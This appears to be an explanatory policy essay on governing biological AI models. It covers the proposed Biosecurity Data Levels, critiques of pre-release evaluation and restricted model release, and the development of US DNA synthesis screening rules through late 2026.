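In February 2026 Bloomfield, Pannu and a partly new group of colleagues returned to the problem of sensitive data in a second *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. A companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out the scheme in more detail. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to how much the data would help a model gain a capability of concern:

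- **BDL-0** covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay free of restrictions.
- **BDL-1** covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.
- **BDL-2** covers data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect.
- **BDL-3** covers data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment.
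- **BDL-4** covers data on altered viruses, from families that could cause human pandemics, with traits more dangerous than those of known natural strains.

The controls become stricter at each level. At BDL-1, researchers would need managed access, and the data's provider would record who used what. At BDL-2, they would also have to prove their identity and credentials, and at BDL-3 they would need approval for the particular use. BDL-4 would add screening in advance. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside secure computing systems, bringing their code to the data and taking away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

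The rules would apply only to newly created data, whoever paid for the research. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, and a committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal were added after the 2024 article. They draw on lessons from the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and whose decisions are very hard to challenge.

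More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had debated the risks of early genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports this as an endorsement of the framework itself, but the companion paper describes only support for data controls in general and offers the five levels as a way to design them.

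The proposal describes its levels as a set of hypotheses and its examples of data at each level as preliminary. The scheme assumes that a model needs data closely related to a capability in order to acquire it. If models can learn dangerous skills from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the levels will need revision, and the proposal notes that some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. Berke, one of the lead authors, raised the same doubt in *Scientific American*. The proposal also acknowledges that secure systems large enough to train AI would be expensive, and that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

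### Criticism of data controls

A year before the second *Science* article, the National Academies committee had argued that risky data are hard to define. Researchers usually cannot tell which parts of the training data lead a model to make a particular prediction. The committee wrote that they therefore cannot feasibly identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent dangerous predictions while preserving related beneficial ones. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

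Removing viral proteins from ESM3's training data did little harm to its performance on other proteins, so a broad exclusion need not ruin a model. But this only partly addresses the committee's concern, which was about beneficial uses closely related to dangerous ones, such as checking that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. A model trained on little viral data will be bad at those too.

The data levels avoid some of the problem because they restrict who may use the data rather than banning training on them. A vaccine researcher with approval could still train a model on BDL-3 data. However, the committee doubted that All of Us, a large American health study, was a suitable example for the data used to train biological AI. The study lets researchers build models inside its secure system but not take them out, which makes the models much less useful to other scientists.

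*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)*, by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, raises the more practical concern that much of the early work on the new coronavirus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

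The data-level proposal accounts for this by lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and in early January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. The problem may be worse than the critic suggests, because BDL-1 includes ordinary genome sequences from viruses that infect animals or people. If read literally, that definition would have put the first SARS-CoV-2 genome under managed access until a panel decided otherwise. It would help to keep data on a newly discovered human virus open unless the board acted to restrict them, though this would leave some dangerous data exposed in the meantime.

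### Whether the data levels replace the 2024 proposal

The data levels add to the 2024 proposal by developing its recommendation for rules on sharing sensitive new data. The companion paper does not withdraw the recommendation to evaluate models.

The new scheme would reduce how much evaluation has to accomplish. Its proponents argue that publishing a model's weights is less worrying if the most sensitive data stay under control, because outsiders will find it harder to add the missing knowledge. This could appeal to scientists who dislike restrictions on models. Data are also more practical to control than computing, since measuring the traits of dangerous viruses takes skilled people and costly laboratories.

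For the small model trained on unpublished viral data, the data levels could do nearly everything the 2024 law would have done. Its developers would train it inside a secure system. The system's operators could require safety tests before letting a model out, and would keep inside the system the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The agency would no longer depend on the laboratory to report itself, because the laboratory would have classified its data before collecting any.

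The scheme would do much less about the other three models in the table. Anyone could still use data already in public databases, and an agent may need no sensitive data if it can operate software that someone else has trained. The data levels would not prevent a large model from learning to design dangerous viruses from public sequences. Such a model would be evaluated only under the first criterion, and only if regulators had set the threshold low enough.

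## Whether evaluation and restricted release can work

### The tests the authors want

An evaluation under the proposal would look only for a few dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or get past the immune system and medical treatments. Experts have spent years judging proposed laboratory experiments by similar criteria, and the authors think that experience would carry over to AI.

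The most direct test would be to make what a model designs and see what it does, but that could create the kind of pathogen the evaluation is meant to prevent. The authors therefore suggest harmless proxies. For example, testers could check whether a future laboratory run by AI can make a benign pathogen from scratch without human help. They might treat the result as worrying if the AI automated at least a certain percentage of the steps.

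Setting the threshold in advance protects developers from officials who might change it after seeing a result. But the percentage of steps an AI automates is a poor measure of danger, because some steps are much harder than others. An AI that automates nine out of ten steps adds little danger if the remaining step takes years to learn, but a great deal if anyone can do it.

Proxies have a similar weakness. The AI-designed phages of 2025 would have met a threshold of "designs a working virus", although phages are among the easiest viruses to design. Testers cannot safely measure the real danger to check how well a proxy predicts it. It would make sense to respond to a high score with closer expert review, and to restrict a model only after that review.

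### Choosing the capabilities

Five of the article's ten authors later worked on what evaluations should test for. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues took the categories that US policy already used for risky laboratory research and gave examples of matching AI abilities. They advise against building tests around lists of named pathogens because, although such lists are easy to follow, a model might help create a threat that is not on any of them. They would first test for abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. Tests for toxins and for pathogens that do not spread could come later because the harm these cause is self-limiting.

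They also suggest that developers could test models cheaply with the benchmarks they already use to show how good their models are. The team behind the genome model Evo 2 used ProteinGym this way, comparing the model's predictions about mutated proteins with laboratory measurements. Developers usually want a high score, but the team wanted Evo 2 to score low on proteins from human viruses, and it did.

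This method needs no new experiments. However, a good score on single proteins is weak evidence about whether a whole virus would spread, and it may not distinguish powerful models from ordinary ones. Curtis and colleagues, members of the protein-design network Rosetta Commons, note that one of the best tools for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins trains on a laptop in minutes. If that tool already scores well, a large model that also scores well adds little to the risk. They therefore recommend measuring what a new model adds to existing tools, which seems right.

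Pannu and colleagues want to tie each threshold in advance to a particular response, such as limiting who may use the model. They acknowledge that some companies keep their biosecurity tests private because the contents could help an attacker, and propose a secure system through which developers and governments could share them. Secret tests would make compulsory evaluation harder to run fairly, since a developer could not easily challenge a result without seeing the test.

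### Objections from protein designers

Curtis and colleagues sent their response to the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024. They cited the *Science* article as one of several approaches to the problem and raised three difficulties with evaluating biological models.

Curtis and colleagues first argued that almost any ability worth testing for is dual-use. Many cancer treatments, for example, work by destroying particular human cells. Both they and Pannu and colleagues cited EVEscape, a model that forecasts mutations that help a virus escape immunity. Pannu and colleagues described the research behind it as the only one of their examples that scientists had fully realized and validated. Curtis and colleagues cited it as a tool that might have predicted new COVID-19 variants.

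An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but officials would still have to decide whether the benefits outweigh the danger. The proposal calls for them to lean toward openness but doesn't explain how much danger would justify restricting release.

They also argued that a biological model cannot recognize a malicious user. Testers can check whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests because the wording may reveal what the user wants, but an amino acid sequence reveals no such intent, and a structure predictor that withheld some of its predictions would fail at its purpose. This is a good objection to building refusals into biological models, but the *Science* proposal was to test what models can do. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for controlling access, because whoever runs a model can check a user's identity even when the input doesn't show what the user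 intends.

No single test would suit every biological AI tool, because the tools do different jobs. One draws the backbone of a new protein, another proposes amino acids to fit a backbone, and a third predicts the shape of a finished chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperform large general models on specific tasks. Testers therefore could not examine only the largest model and assume that the others were weaker. The *Science* proposal calls for a frequently updated set of tests, and its narrow definition of the models covered would keep their number small. But each new type of model might need its own test, and its developers would have to wait while somebody built one.

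The response's most damaging evidence shows that the system the *Science* paper proposed to make compulsory had no working example. Curtis and colleagues described four teams that had assessed the risks of their own biological models, including the makers of Evo, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3. All four apparently began these assessments after the main training was finished. None tested designs in a laboratory, and Curtis and colleagues knew of no team that had decided beforehand what result would require action.

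Even so, the two groups agree on much. Curtis and colleagues called better evaluations a top priority, wanted them to cover only the models most likely to be dangerous, and preferred testing for capabilities to using lists of pathogens. The main difference is that Curtis and colleagues wanted evidence of risk before any restrictions. They also did not endorse a compulsory law.

### Do scientists believe the safety argument?

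Curtis and colleagues also surveyed their community in November 2024. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, about three-quarters of them during a conference in Denmark. Roughly half had come across a published article whose safety or security implications worried them. Respondents were widely split on whether such concerns ever justify limiting access to protein-design tools. Most did not find developers' stated reasons for past limits credible.

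The survey's sample was small and self-selected, and most respondents worked in Europe, so it cannot show what protein designers think in general. It does suggest that many accept the risk in principle but distrust the people who cite it.

The response gives two examples of why, both involving Google DeepMind. The company withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, to prevent unsafe uses, but some researchers doubted this was the only reason. *Nature* then published the AlphaFold 3 paper without code or weights. After an open letter from scientists, a DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Curtis and colleagues thought this raised questions about the original justification.

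A government evaluation could reduce distrust of companies that cite biosecurity as a reason to keep their model weights private. Under the proposal, an outside agency would decide whether a model was dangerous, so a company could not easily give that reason once its model had passed. But the agency would have to publish the reasons for its decisions, and it could not publish them all in full because some tests would need to stay secret.

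### Open weights and a test done once

A model can change soon after its release. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that other scientists fine-tuned it on a benign family of these viruses within weeks of its publication. Fine-tuning a published model is often much cheaper than training a new one. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, which summarizes a 2026 *Nature* feature, reports later studies in which researchers partly undid such exclusions.

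Testing a model only as its developers built it would therefore miss part of the risk. The *Science* proposal acknowledges that the rules must account for later fine-tuning but does not explain how. The agency could also fine-tune each model on harmless viral data and test the modified version. This would better show what an outsider could do with the weights, although it could not cover fine-tuning on data that nobody has collected yet.

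A test result can also become outdated when other software improves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for the leading AI developers, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. A model might pass an evaluation in 2026 and become much more useful to an attacker two years later, when a better agent can operate it.

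Curtis and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations for as long as a model is in use. If people can reach the model only through an online interface, the developer can easily respond to a bad result by adding limits or withdrawing the model. After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people about the copies they already have, so it would be reasonable to demand a wider margin of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model online. Bloomfield and colleagues recognize that published weights carry special risks but do not propose separate thresholds.

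### Ways of releasing a model

Biosecurity specialists call the range of options between publishing everything and keeping the weights private managed access. In NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello propose that access depend on how risky a tool is. They add that managing access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool, as well as who gets it.

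| Type of release | What other scientists get | If a danger appears later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Code and weights, which they can inspect and change | Nobody can recall the copies | Attackers get the same freedom |
| Managed access | Access that depends on the tool's risk and the user's needs | The operator can withdraw access, unless users already hold the weights | Somebody must vet users, some of whom will face delays or refusals |
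| Online interface only | Results, without the weights | The developer can limit or withdraw the model | Others cannot fully check or build on the work |

Withholding a model's code or weights is a serious problem for science. Curtis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reproduce and verify a finding without them. Some advances have also come from outsiders who altered the inner workings of a published model, which an online interface would not allow.

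Restrictions could also hurt academic careers. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that the norms and incentives of academia favor releasing code and weights. A young researcher who cannot release them may lose users and citations to a rival who can, and a national law would not prevent this if the rival worked abroad.

Restricted release could both help and hinder poorly funded laboratories. The Rosetta Commons summary of the *Nature* feature reports a concern that badly designed safeguards would hold back researchers who rely on open-source software to study disease. But Curtis and colleagues note that web servers have brought protein-design tools to people who lack the computers to run them. An online interface might suit such a laboratory well, unless the laboratory needed to adapt the model to a local disease or the host shut the service down.

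Developers may also lack money. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic group might be unable to run an access system, which could leave its model unavailable to everyone. They ask for outside support with any access controls on academic models. The *Science* proposal calls for enough funding to make reviews quick but does not mention paying to host models that fail evaluation. Without that funding, restricting access to a university model could in effect ban its use.

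### Controlling DNA synthesis instead

David Baker and George Church made the main rival proposal in January 2024, seven months before the *Science* article. They wanted to control DNA synthesis, the step where a digital design becomes physical. Everyone who makes synthetic DNA, including laboratories with their own machines, would screen each sequence and keep a record of it. Investigators could search the records only in an emergency. Baker and Church feared that overly strict AI rules would slow protein design, and they wanted funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage the use of biosecurity as an excuse for not sharing new methods.

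Records of DNA orders matter because screening mostly compares orders with known threats, and an AI-designed protein may not resemble anything in nature. If a new threat appeared, investigators could use the records to trace the DNA to whoever ordered it. Baker and Church expected tracing to work because nobody was likely to create a dangerous agent on the first attempt, so earlier orders would be on record. That assumption looks reasonable for current models, but it becomes weaker as models improve and people need fewer attempts.

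Bloomfield and colleagues strongly support compulsory screening but argue that it would not be enough. They say that no country legally required it in 2024, and that a skilled attacker could avoid detection even if every country did. They are responding to the view that digital designs are harmless by themselves, which is slightly stronger than what Baker and Church wrote. They do not discuss the proposal to keep records, but their point about evasion applies to it too, because a log cannot include DNA made outside the system.

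Later research supports the worry about detection. The Rosetta Commons summary describes studies in which AI tools designed variants of known threats that standard screening software could miss, though laboratory tests of whether such variants still worked had mixed results. Curtis and colleagues expect existing screening tools to become less effective as design improves. They want the government to fund new tools that predict what a sequence does, and they argue that open-source design tools help defenders keep up. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. The watermark is meant to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship, but it can only help with models whose developers adopt it.

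Screening has a large advantage over pre-release evaluation because it applies to DNA orders whatever software produced the design. It can catch an order designed with a model published years ago, or one placed by an AI agent outside the definition of an advanced biological model. If a government could adopt only one of the two policies, screening would be the better choice. Evaluation would then be most useful for future models whose designs a screener could not recognize.

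### US screening rules in late 2026

US policy on nucleic acid screening has developed slowly. The government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It later made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal life-sciences funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in June that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new version existed.

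The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules, which come fully into force in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
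- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy is stronger than the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Its record-keeping rules also adopt part of what Baker and Church wanted. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, the same gap that Bloomfield and colleagues criticized in 2024. A future president could also change the policy.

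*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on *Science*'s coverage, gives three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use, and that a person can alter DNA without ordering any.

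Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Melissa Hopkins, who works at the same Johns Hopkins center as Inglesby, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the US.

Only Congress can extend the American rules to private buyers. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. The House has a similar bill, and both have bipartisan support. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, and GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory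 nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* urged Congress to act in its current session. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when that session ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress.
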